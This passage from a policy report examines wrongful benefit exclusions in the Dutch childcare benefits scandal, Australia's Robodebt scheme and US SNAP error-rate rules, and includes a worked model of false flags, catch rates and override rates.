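That percentage does not show that the model was good at finding people who were not entitled to the benefit, because under the strict rules officials applied, a parent who did not send the right papers could lose money she was entitled to. For the agency's study, staff examined 600 childcare claims that the model had selected. Officials had written to 448 of the parents for information, and 221 had replied incompletely or not at all. Officials sent a reminder to only 71 of those 221. Without a reminder, a parent had no second chance before officials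 cut or stopped the benefit. The agency chose the sample by outcome, so these proportions may not hold for all 26,000 claims, but they show how little effort officials often made to find out why a parent had not answered.

The agency compared these claims with 600 others that it had selected only because the amounts were high. Officials were even less likely to send reminders in the high-amount group, sending 14 for 197 missing or incomplete replies. They also phoned people in that group less often. The agency concluded that officials had treated the claims the model selected no more harshly than other claims under review.

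Two outside professors checked the study's design and results, but the agency was investigating itself. Its staff recorded only what their colleagues had done, not whether the decisions were right. Comparing two groups that were both handled strictly also cannot show that either was treated fairly. The study found one sign that selection by the model affected officials' attitudes. Officials more often marked people for special handling in future if the model had selected them, although the mark seldom led to another check.

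### Suspicion of whole groups

In 2013 the tax office set up a team called CAF to find people who organised benefit fraud, often through childcare agencies. Its investigations began with tips from the police, municipal health services or other tax staff. A tip might be that a childminder had too many children in her care, or that someone had logged in to several parents' accounts from one internet address. Staff then retrieved data on all the parents involved, including their nationalities, because they thought a shared background could point to organised fraud. They had no fixed policy for deciding what to do next and relied mainly on their experience.

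The investigators sometimes looked up risk scores to add to a tip, but they did not use the model to choose their cases. In these investigations, parents with nothing wrong in their own claims came under suspicion because they used the same agency as someone else. The compensation scheme later recognised this as a separate form of bias in cases where officials had wrongly reduced a parent's benefit after a group investigation.

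In January 2014, the tax office found false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, sent from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, staff retrieved data on every Ghanaian national who had applied for benefits since the start of 2013, of whom 6,047 had applied for childcare benefit. Amnesty calls this an investigation of all 6,047, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens established only that staff had retrieved the data. The tax office said it had taken no further action against them, which the authority could not confirm. The staff's analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

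Prejudice also affected selections that officials made by hand, without a database. Amnesty describes officials who selected families with Caribbean roots this way and called them an "Antillean nest".

### The blacklist

The tax office also kept a central database of fraud signals, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which became known as its blacklist. A signal was a note that someone might be committing fraud, and several divisions could add or change one. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025), which draws on an investigation by the accountants PwC, reports that the divisions followed different procedures, so an official who opened a record could not always tell who had entered the suspicion or what anyone had done about it.

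The office kept a separate monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and people stayed on it for 4.8 years on average. If one of several risk models flagged someone on the list, their claim went to an official for review. Until 2019, staff also used data from the list to train and test those models. More checks gave officials more chances to find something wrong, and the results could make similar people look suspicious.

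Enbergs and colleagues also describe a checkbox labelled "1x1". A tick meant that someone still had to assess the case. Officials at the debt collection centre thought it meant proven fraud, so they refused those people a personal payment plan. They had misread a colleague's note, not a fraud accusation from the software, and nothing on the screen showed them their mistake.

In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax office, €2.75 million for the office's unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In April 2022, it imposed a second fine of €3.7 million over FSV, the tax office's fraud blacklist.

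### Recovery rules and the courts

A wrong suspicion became ruinous when the office started to collect the debt. Parents had to repay at once unless the office let them pay in instalments, which it refused to anyone it considered guilty of intent or gross negligence. To get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster, it applied that label by default to people marked as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000, without examining what they had done or intended. The poor family that was €100 short would have owed more than three times the €3,000 threshold, so if an official had marked the family as fraudulent, the office would have treated the size of the debt as proof of guilt.

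The office also had a financial reason not to examine claims too closely. Amnesty reports that the office had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them. Every claim that an official cleared made this target harder to reach.

Parents could object and then appeal to a court. But of the nearly 93,000 childcare and rent benefit claims that the model selected, only 3,700 led to an objection and 334 to an appeal. Other claimants may still have disagreed with the decisions. According to Amnesty, parents who asked what was wrong with their claim often got no answer, and it is hard to contest an accusation without knowing what it is. The model's secrecy cannot fully explain why officials didn't answer, since an official who stopped a benefit over a missing document presumably knew which one was missing.

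The administrative courts could have rejected the all-or-nothing reading early on. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the House of Representatives' 2024 inquiry report, concluded that the courts had known of its devastating results and ignored them. The office imposed the debts, but the courts' acceptance of this reading helps explain why it could go on doing so for years. By accepting it, the courts also showed officials that harsh decisions were lawful.

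### Did an algorithm do it?

The inquiry committee questioned witnesses under oath at 40 hearings and blamed all three branches of government. Only one of its six main conclusions concerns the use of data and risk profiles. The others concern badly made laws, the treatment of small mistakes as fraud, the lack of legal protection, budget pressure and members of parliament who had demanded a tough approach.

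The committee found that some of the model's indicators had no statistical relevance, that nobody had corrected for bias, and that the office had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. That confusion mattered because officials who were looking for fraud received a score built to find mistakes.

The model helped determine which parents came under scrutiny, but how much they had to repay depended largely on the rules. Without the model, officials would have checked other people under the same rules, and the comparison with the high-amount claims suggests that they would have been about as strict. If officials had not read the rules as all-or-nothing, the model would still have discriminated, and poor and foreign parents would still have faced more delays and paperwork, but a parent who was €100 short would have owed about €100.

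Most of the compensated parents seem to have got into trouble without being selected by the model. It selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 had been recognised as victims of the affair by January 2024. The total number of compensated parents later reached 44,000, so the model had selected roughly one in eight of them. The true proportion could be somewhat higher, because the total was counted later and may include some parents who were not victims. Amnesty calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal.

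The reviewing officials used some judgement in deciding whether the evidence satisfied the rules, and they cleared many claims. They had much less freedom to decide what should happen to an entitled parent who had made a small mistake, because the office had already settled that in its reading of the law. An explanation of the score would have helped them notice a discriminatory reason for a check, but it would not have let them reduce a €9,600 demand to €100.

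Officials could still act, because the rules did not forbid a reminder letter or a phone call. In the foreword to the full Dutch report, published by the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the committee insists that the affair resulted from choices by individuals. It adds that in some cases someone had the courage to intervene and things went differently.

### Compensation without reliable records

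In 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims and expected several thousand of them. It set a minimum payment of €30,000. By July 2026 nearly 70,000 people had registered as possible victims, according to *Overview of the status of those affected*, an entry in the government's Algorithm Register. This total is not a count of wrongful exclusions, because it includes duplicate applications and people whom the agency does not regard as victims. The entry describes software that tracks applicants' progress and alerts staff when, for example, a parent has no personal caseworker. Staff check special cases by hand.

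In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. It relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, their compensation would total at least €600 million.

The dispute is about "stop letters". The government had decided that the tax office was biased if it stopped a parent's benefit without first sending one, because the parent then had no chance to defend herself. Many parents said they had not received one. The office had records of the letters it had sent, but senior officials and politicians assumed that the records were incomplete and would not let staff use them. Staff warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters. In early 2026 the government's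 audit service examined the records and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

The government understandably believed the parents, because its own office had disbelieved them for years, often wrongly, and politicians feared doing so again. Refusing to check made them less likely to turn away a real victim but much more likely to pay someone who was not one. They could have used the letter records as evidence without treating them as decisive.

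NRC's figure is not a final count either, because a record can show that the office sent a letter but not that its decision was fair. A parent who received a letter might still have lost a year's benefit over a missing signature. The compensation rules treat such harshness and a wrongful accusation of intent or gross negligence as separate grounds for compensation. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not establish the number without reassessing every file.

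Reassessment may not settle the matter, because many of the records are missing or unreliable. The tax office told the data protection authority in 2017 that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, but its benefits director admitted two years later that this was wrong. An employee had deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing privacy rules, so the authority could not find out how often staff had run such searches. Nobody had documented how the model was trained before March 2016.

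Even where the file survives, it may not show whether a parent was entitled to the money. When the benefits agency studied its old decisions in 2024, it did not try to judge whether they had been right. It explained that the rules and the available information might have changed since the decisions were made, and that an official reviewing the same case now might reach a different conclusion.

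## What did Robodebt take away from Australian compliance officers?

Dutch officials opened the file of every parent the risk model selected, but the Australian government hoped its officials would seldom have to open a file under its debt recovery scheme, which became known as Robodebt. The government compared the income benefit recipients had declared with what their employers had told the tax office, and demanded money back when the two did not match. From 2015 to 2019, it based many of these demands on a calculation that gave wrong answers for people with irregular earnings and could not lawfully be the only proof of a debt.

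### How officers used to settle a mismatch

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone out of work told Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, what she had earned in the past two weeks, and Centrelink reduced her payment if the amount was over a limit. Counting by the fortnight meant that people got help when they had little or no income. But the tax office had only the total an employer had paid someone and the period it covered, which the employer could give as the whole financial year.

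The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked out about 20,000 of the largest and most suspicious mismatches for its compliance officers, the frontline officials who check for overpayments. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later described their work in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An officer looked through the file, then contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employers to give more detail about what they had paid before deciding whether to raise a debt. Officers rarely divided a yearly figure evenly across the year, and when they did, it was usually because the recipient agreed that she had earned a steady wage.

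By 2014 the department's compliance branch was under pressure to check many more people, and its staff came up with the idea for Robodebt. The department had about 867,000 mismatches on record from just three financial years, and at 20,000 a year, officers would have needed more than 43 years to investigate them all. They had probably recovered most of the money already, because they had always taken the biggest cases first. But the government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt, and it could not save that much if officers had to chase employers for payslips.

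Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch, had reservations about putting forward an untested proposal, according to Macdonald (2023) in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

### A debt of A$5,525 that nobody owed

Under Robodebt, the department sent the recipient a letter telling her to go online and explain the mismatch. If she did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software used income averaging, which divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. In any fortnight where this average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the software treated her as overpaid.

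Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights from July to December, A$26,000 in all, then loses his job and properly draws benefits from January to June. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, a rule invented for illustration and simpler than the real ones. He earns nothing while out of work, so he is entitled to the full benefit. Averaging spreads his earnings over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. That is A$850 over the limit, so the software calculates that he was overpaid by half that amount, A$425, in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits. The total is A$5,525, and he owes none of it. The department could also add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,077.50.

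The calculation is wrong because the dates he worked are missing. If his employer had reported them as July to December, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight he worked and nothing to later ones, and there would have been no debt. An officer who asked the employer would have learned the dates.

Instead, the man had to prove it himself. He might have to produce payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. His employer might have gone out of business. If he logged on and correctly confirmed that he had earned A$26,000 that year, the software would average it and raise the debt, and nothing on the screen warned him of this.

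The department had good reason to expect wrong debts. When it tested the method in 2014, just over 95 percent of the averaged debts differed from those staff calculated by hand, according to an Attorney-General's Department summary of the Royal Commission's report. The summary does not give the size of the differences, and some may have been small. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients never responded, far more than had been budgeted for. Many of the letters in the full scheme went to people who had left benefits years before and might have moved house. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

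### What officers knew, and whom they told

The department still employed compliance officers, but it kept them away from the cases. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online, and it told officers to send recipients back to the website.

In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that the system was producing wrong debts, through double-counted wages and other errors, and that officers had been instructed not to correct mistakes. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the allegation that officers "are not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that the recipient or employer had already sent in. So an officer might have had the man's payslips on file and still have been unable to use them. This is one anonymous person's account,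 but the department soon added a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as a tacit admission that some of the complaints were right.

The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, learned of the allegations on 10 January and, in less than 15 minutes, dictated a response that did not address the inaccurate debts. The department's media statement called the worker's claims incorrect.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had been raising similar concerns since early 2016. She could see that the process did not gather the information an officer needs to investigate a mismatch and calculate a debt. She told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then her director. On 25 January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, emailed all staff to complain of misrepresentations in the media and assure them that the way the department assessed income had not changed. Taylor replied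 the same day. The Royal Commission found that Campbell's assurance was false and that she did not engage with what Taylor had told her.

*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions in which some frontline workers went further and said that they and their bosses had known the scheme was illegal. This was easier to say in 2023 than in 2016, and the Royal Commission warned against assuming that the staff who gave evidence spoke for everyone. There is much stronger evidence that officers knew the debts were often wrong, because they said so at the time.

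Compliance officers' managers had little incentive to pass on staff concerns. The managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and the minister's briefings during 2016 did not mention the concerns. A later inquiry into officials' conduct, reported by SBS, found that employees felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating.

### Would a human reviewer have helped?

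iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission describing Robodebt's software as "a system of business rules", which stayed the same until someone rewrote them. The software did not learn from past cases or produce a score that nobody could explain. An officer who knew the rule could have checked the calculation with a pocket calculator. The arithmetic was correct, but it relied on an assumption that was often false.

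Officers ran the process by hand for the first year because the online platform was not ready in July 2015. They still raised debts based on averaged income when recipients did not respond, and the department's use of averaging rose sharply.

In 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, Tudge restored some of the human work. An official had to complete a manual step before the department could calculate a debt by averaging. From February to August, the department also paused averaging for people who had received a letter but had not finished the review. The online system worked so badly that the government had to let people phone staff, and from 2018 it brought in labour hire workers to help. Some staff told the Royal Commission that they felt ill-prepared for distressed callers and feared giving wrong advice.

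In the second half of 2016, about 20 percent of the reviews triggered by the letters ended without a debt. In the next version of the scheme, about 48 percent of the people who got a letter ended up with no debt. This suggests that the changes spared many people a wrong debt, although the manual step was only one of those changes and the figures don't isolate its effect. But the department still used averaging in between 52 and 66 percent of the debts it raised in the following three financial years. When a recipient sent nothing in, the official could still rely on the same false assumption as before.

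Reviewing those debts could not have made them lawful. The Federal Court declared in 2019 that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. This applied whether the decision-maker was a person or a program. An official who had only the averaged figure to support the man's A$5,525 debt could lawfully either drop the case or find out when he had worked.

A reviewer could therefore have helped a great deal, but only by doing the compliance officers' old job. She would have needed time to contact employers, permission to use the evidence on file, and the authority to close a case for lack of proof. At its height the scheme sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers used to review in a year. Hiring enough people to investigate them all properly would have cancelled much of the saving the scheme was meant to make.

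The Royal Commission put more weight on automation than this, calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm" that the scheme did. The commission was right about the scale, and about how the department treated people. An officer on the phone might have noticed, as the software could not, that someone was ill or desperate. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme. But officers applying the same rule by hand would also have sent people demands for money they did not owe.

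### Why tribunal losses did not stop the scheme

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with that law. Officials at Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from the proposal. The version ministers approved in March 2015 said there would be no change to how the department assessed income.

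People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace an official's decision with its own. They won several cases. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. The department's lawyers saw no grounds for appeal.

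The department then followed the tribunal's orders in each individual case but went on averaging everyone else's income, according to the summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It could get away with this because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Recipients who had never heard of Carney's ruling could not cite it, and the department did not mention such rulings to other tribunal members. Some members accepted averaging, which gave the department an excuse to treat the question as open. If the department had appealed and lost, the higher level of the tribunal would have settled the matter in public.

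Appeals also help only the people who make them. As in the Netherlands, appealing was hard because the debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme as a whole in early 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him. When he pressed them, they handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet their concerns. His report in April concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and for the next two years ministers cited it whenever anyone questioned them.

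Two women took the government to the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February 2019, the department used other evidence to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping the case would end before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato filed hers in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said averaged data was not enough without further evidence of a steady income. The government settled with Amato and agreed to the court's declaration. On 19 November 2019 it announced it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

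### The bill, and who answered for it

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.75 billion in debts. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission, said there were 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily (2023). His number is higher, probably because it includes people who had not yet paid anything.

The government gave up every debt based even partly on averaging, so both figures include some people who had been overpaid. Nobody knows how many, because finding out would have required the enquiries that the department had stopped making.

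Recipients also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. SBS reports that the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$1.8 billion the following year, while Information Age puts the cost of settlements in the hundreds of millions. The larger figure presumably includes refunds and cancelled debts as well as compensation, so it should not be added to the sums above.

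The scheme also failed financially. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the scheme saved only an estimated A$406 million. Running and then unwinding it cost A$971 million, for a net loss of A$565 million.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first decided not to investigate. The *Inspector’s Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission’s decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) identified the main issue as the conduct of the NACC's head after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six. An investigation under a deputy commissioner began in April 2025.

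The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), released in March, found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled officials at Social Services who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they made during the investigation cannot be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

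The other four were cleared of corruption. They included Campbell and Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. Morrison's clearance is easier to reconcile with these findings than Campbell's, because a minister can fail badly at his job without being corrupt. Felicity de Somerville, from whose bank account the scheme took A$11,500 without warning in 2017, called the decision not to press charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

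### What the Royal Commission wanted done about automation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, two of them specifically on automated decisions. The first is that the government should consider a single legal framework for automation. Agencies that automate decisions should also give people a clear way to seek a review, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The second is for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including whether they are fair and whether people can use the system. Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, reports that the government has accepted 56 of the recommendations fully or in principle, and a law on automated decisions is planned.

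Neither of these two recommendations would require an official to approve each decision. An outside expert with access to the rules could have spotted the flaw in averaging before the first letter went out, and would have needed to spot it only once. Separately, the commission recommended that Services Australia consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and that managers have a process for responding to what staff report. Such a process might have got Taylor an answer in 2016. The commission also recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that raise significant points of law, so that other people with averaged debts could find a ruling like Carney's.

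## How many wrongful exclusions should be expected, and how many can a reviewer prevent?

Telangana says its software makes a wrong match in less than 5 percent of cases, but it has not explained what it counts as a case. If a case is a person the software flags, then fewer than 5 percent of flagged people are eligible, and the software is quite accurate. If a case is an eligible person, the software could be wrongly flagging close to 5 percent of all eligible people. Most of its flags could then be wrong, because eligible people usually far outnumber ineligible ones.

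### From error rates to households

In an invented example, an agency checks a million households, 5 percent of which are not entitled to their benefit. The software flags 80 percent of these 50,000 households, which gives 40,000 correct flags. It also flags 5 percent of the 950,000 entitled households, which gives 47,500 false flags. So 54 percent of the flags are wrong. If only 5 percent of the flags were wrong, there would be about 2,100 false flags alongside the 40,000 correct ones.

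Officials then review every flag and stop the benefit unless they reject the flag. Their catch rate is the share of false flags they reject before anyone loses money. If they catch half, 23,750 entitled households still lose their benefits. If they catch 1 percent, 47,025 lose them, almost as many as without any review.

The general formula is:

wrongful exclusions = N(1 − p)f(1 − c)

Of N households, a share p are not entitled to the benefit, so N(1 − p) are entitled. The software wrongly flags a share f of the entitled households, where f is the false positive rate. Officials correct a share c of those errors, where c is the catch rate, so N(1 − p)f(1 − c) entitled households are still wrongly excluded.

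The detection rate d, the share of ineligible households that the software flags, does not appear in the formula, so an agency can raise it from 80 to 90 percent without protecting any entitled households. But together with p and f, it determines how far an official should trust a flag. If only 1 percent of the million households were ineligible, the same software would correctly flag 8,000 households and wrongly flag 49,500, so 86 percent of its flags would be wrong. An official who learned to trust the software in an office with a lot of fraud would trust it far too much in an office with little.

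### Moving the threshold

If the software produces a risk score, the agency chooses the threshold above which it flags a claim. As with Telangana's matching threshold, a higher threshold flags fewer entitled households but misses more ineligible ones. The table gives the numbers for the same million households, again using invented rates.

| Threshold | Ineligible, flagged | Ineligible, missed | Entitled, flagged | Wrongly cut off if officials catch half |
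|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (d = 60%, f = 1%) | 30,000 | 20,000 | 9,500 | 4,750 |
| Middle (d = 80%, f = 5%) | 40,000 | 10,000 | 47,500 | 23,750 |
| Low (d = 95%, f = 15%) | 47,500 | 2,500 | 142,500 | 71,250 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 10,000 more ineligible households and adds 38,000 false flags, about four for each extra correct one. Lowering it from middle to low adds nearly 13 false flags for each extra correct one. A useful score ranks the most suspicious claims first, so the further down the list an agency goes, the more entitled people it flags for each ineligible person it finds.

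With the high threshold and no review, 9,500 entitled households lose their benefit. To keep the number that low, officials would have to catch 80 percent of the false flags with the middle threshold and 93 percent with the low one. The low threshold would also leave them less time for each file, because it produces 190,000 flags, compared with 39,500 for the high one. Whoever sets the threshold may therefore protect more people than the officials who review the flags. However, the high threshold leaves 20,000 ineligible households still receiving money, and whether that is acceptable is not a statistical question.

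### Why a low override rate proves little

An agency can usually find out its override rate, which is how often its officials reject the software's output, because the computer records it. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it.

A manager who sees only the override rate, the share of flags that officials reject, cannot tell how many wrongful exclusions they prevent. Two offices could both have an override rate of 1 percent and get very different results. In the first, the software makes 40,000 correct flags and 475 false ones. Officials reject 405 flags, all of them false, so their catch rate is 85 percent and 70 entitled households lose their benefit. The second office has the software from the original example, with 87,500 flags. Its officials reject 875 of them more or less at random. About 475 of those are false, so the catch rate is 1 percent and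 47,025 entitled households lose their benefit.

A low override rate is strong evidence against the reviewers once someone has shown that the software is often wrong. In the second office, even if all 875 rejections of flags had been right, the officials would have caught less than 2 percent of the 47,500 false flags.

A high override rate does not prove good judgement either. Officials who tossed a coin over each flag would catch half of the false ones, but would also clear 20,000 households that were not entitled. The share of false flags officials catch shows how many people they protect, but the agency also needs to know how many correct flags they reject to judge whether they can tell the two apart.

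Both measures require knowing who was really entitled, and that information has to come from a source other than the software or the official who approved its output. An agency could have other staff investigate from scratch a random sample of flagged claims, including those it has already stopped. Researchers can measure overrides more easily in experiments, where they know in advance which advice is wrong.

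### Why agencies undercount

Most agencies rely on appeals to find their mistakes. If officials catch half of the false flags in the original example and approve all the correct ones, the agency stops 63,750 benefits, 37 percent of them wrongly. If 2 percent of the wrongly excluded households appeal and all of them win, the agency sees 475 reversals and may conclude that it was right more than 99 percent of the time.

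The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw studied American disability insurance and argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) cites his work in a study of Missouri call centres, where people could lose food assistance without any software flagging them. Applicants had to complete an interview, usually by phone, but the lines were so congested that some people called ten or twenty times without getting through. Callers abandoned 32 percent of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of the state's denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. A court ruled that the state had violated the applicants' right to due process. Nobody knows how many of the people denied for procedural reasons were eligible, because the state turned them away before finding out.

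Wrongful exclusions can also make an agency's accounts look better. If the agency in the example counts every stopped benefit as money saved, and all benefits are the same size, it overstates its true savings by 59 percent, because it counts 23,750 entitled households along with the 40,000 ineligible ones. As at the Dutch tax office, every false flag that an official catches makes the figures look worse.

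Audits could correct estimates of wrongful exclusion, but auditors mostly examine payments, so they usually miss households that received nothing. The British underpayment figure also leaves out these households.

### Two error rates in American food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helped about 41.7 million Americans buy food in an average month of the 2024 fiscal year. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) pays for the benefits, and the states decide who gets them. SNAP is unusual because its auditors examine refusals as well as payments. Each month every state reviews one random sample of households that receive benefits and another of households that it has denied, suspended or cut off, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Report FY 2023*. Federal staff then recheck part of each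 sample.

The first sample is used to calculate the payment error rate, which is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a simulation of AI-targeted reviews, that state auditors interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances. They ignore small discrepancies (up to $56 in fiscal 2024).

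In fiscal 2025 the SNAP payment error rate was 10.62 percent, amounting to $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33. This is not a fraud rate, since most errors are honest mistakes by claimants, officials or programmers. Most overpayments go to households that qualify for SNAP but get the wrong amount. Both findings come from *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), a report from the progressive Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP).

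The second sample is used to calculate the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), the share of denials, suspensions and closures in which the state made at least one mistake. It was 43.81 percent in fiscal 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024*. The 11 percent payment error rate is a share of money and CAPER is a share of decisions, so they can't be used to compare how often states wrongly refuse people with how often they pay the wrong amount.

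### What the 44 percent counts

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, write that 44 percent of SNAP denials "are incorrect". They mention this figure only as background to a trial of an AI tool for unemployment claims, so the trial's results do not depend on it. They cite a web page where the USDA Food and Nutrition Service reported the CAPER for fiscal 2022.

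According to that page, a case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, if the notice to the household was inaccurate, unclear or late, or if the state did not follow the procedures properly and on time. Even a correct denial counts as an error if the state sends the notice late.

USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 2023 figure of 44.5 percent. The decision itself was wrong in 17 percent of cases, or about one in six denials and closures, and auditors classed it as "insufficient" in another 2 percent. Notices had at least one fault in 22 percent of cases, and one case could have several kinds of error. The share of households that were entitled to the benefits they lost or were refused may not be exactly 17 percent, because a state can give the wrong reason for refusing someone who fails to qualify on other grounds.

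In 7 percent of cases the state made the procedural error of sending no notice, and a household that does not know about a decision is unlikely to appeal against it. The published categories do not show whether an applicant who missed an interview could have got through by phone, so a problem like Missouri's might not appear in the figures.

FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, misreads a CAPER above 50 as meaning that a state has wrongly denied or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. CAPER includes procedural errors, but even without them it would be a share of denials rather than of eligible people. Suppose 100 eligible people and five ineligible ones apply, and the state approves 95 of the eligible people and denies everyone else. Half of its ten denials are wrong, but it has wrongly denied only 5 percent of the eligible applicants.

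### What the 2025 law rewards

Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, so a state that overpaid people was spending mostly federal money. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on 4 July 2025, makes states pay part of the cost if their payment error rate is 6 percent or higher. A state pays 5 percent of the cost of its benefits if its error rate is at least 6 percent but below 8, 10 percent if the rate is at least 8 but below 10, and 15 percent if it is 10 or higher, according to Public Consulting Group's *OBBA SNAP Provisions* (2025). Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that California, with an error rate of 10.93 percent, would owe $1.9 billion in the first year.

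Wrongful denials do not count towards this rate, and they carry no comparable penalty. Suppose an official is unsure about the income of a family that is entitled to $200 a month. If she approves $260, the auditors may count a $60 error. If she wrongly refuses the application, the family loses $200, but the payment error rate does not rise.

A state could lower its error rate by refusing families like this. Suppose it pays 1,000 households $200 each, with $20,000 of errors, for an error rate of 10 percent. Of these households, 200 have irregular wages, and the state overpays each of them by $60. They account for $12,000 of the errors, although each is entitled to $140. If the state pushes them out, it pays $160,000 with $8,000 of errors, and its error rate falls to 5 percent. Its share of the cost would drop from 15 percent to nothing, and 200 entitled households would lose their food assistance.

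States can also lower their payment error rates honestly, by training staff or correcting mistakes before the first payment. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 percent in a year, though the rate alone cannot show how much of the drop came from better decisions. Some states are interested in AI tools that catch errors, according to Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026). If they test those tools only on households that receive benefits, they will not learn how many people the tools help exclude. The law has also made careful review harder to afford by cutting the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent in October 2026.

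Supporters of the law reasonably argue that states should bear some of the cost of their mistakes. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Turman (2026) opposes letting states with high error rates keep billing federal taxpayers. But Congress could also have charged states for wrongful denials, which would have given them much less reason to reduce payment errors by denying eligible people.

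Under current law, states start paying on 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028. For the first year, each state can choose its error rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026. After that, what it owes depends on its rate three years earlier. States with a rate of at least 13.33 percent in 2025 get a one-year delay, and those with such a rate in 2026 get a two-year delay. Illinois, at 14.67 percent, would owe nothing in fiscal 2028, while New Jersey, which halved its rate, would owe about $100 million. The rates come from samples, and Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, found that states' shares would vary considerably from year to year by chance alone.

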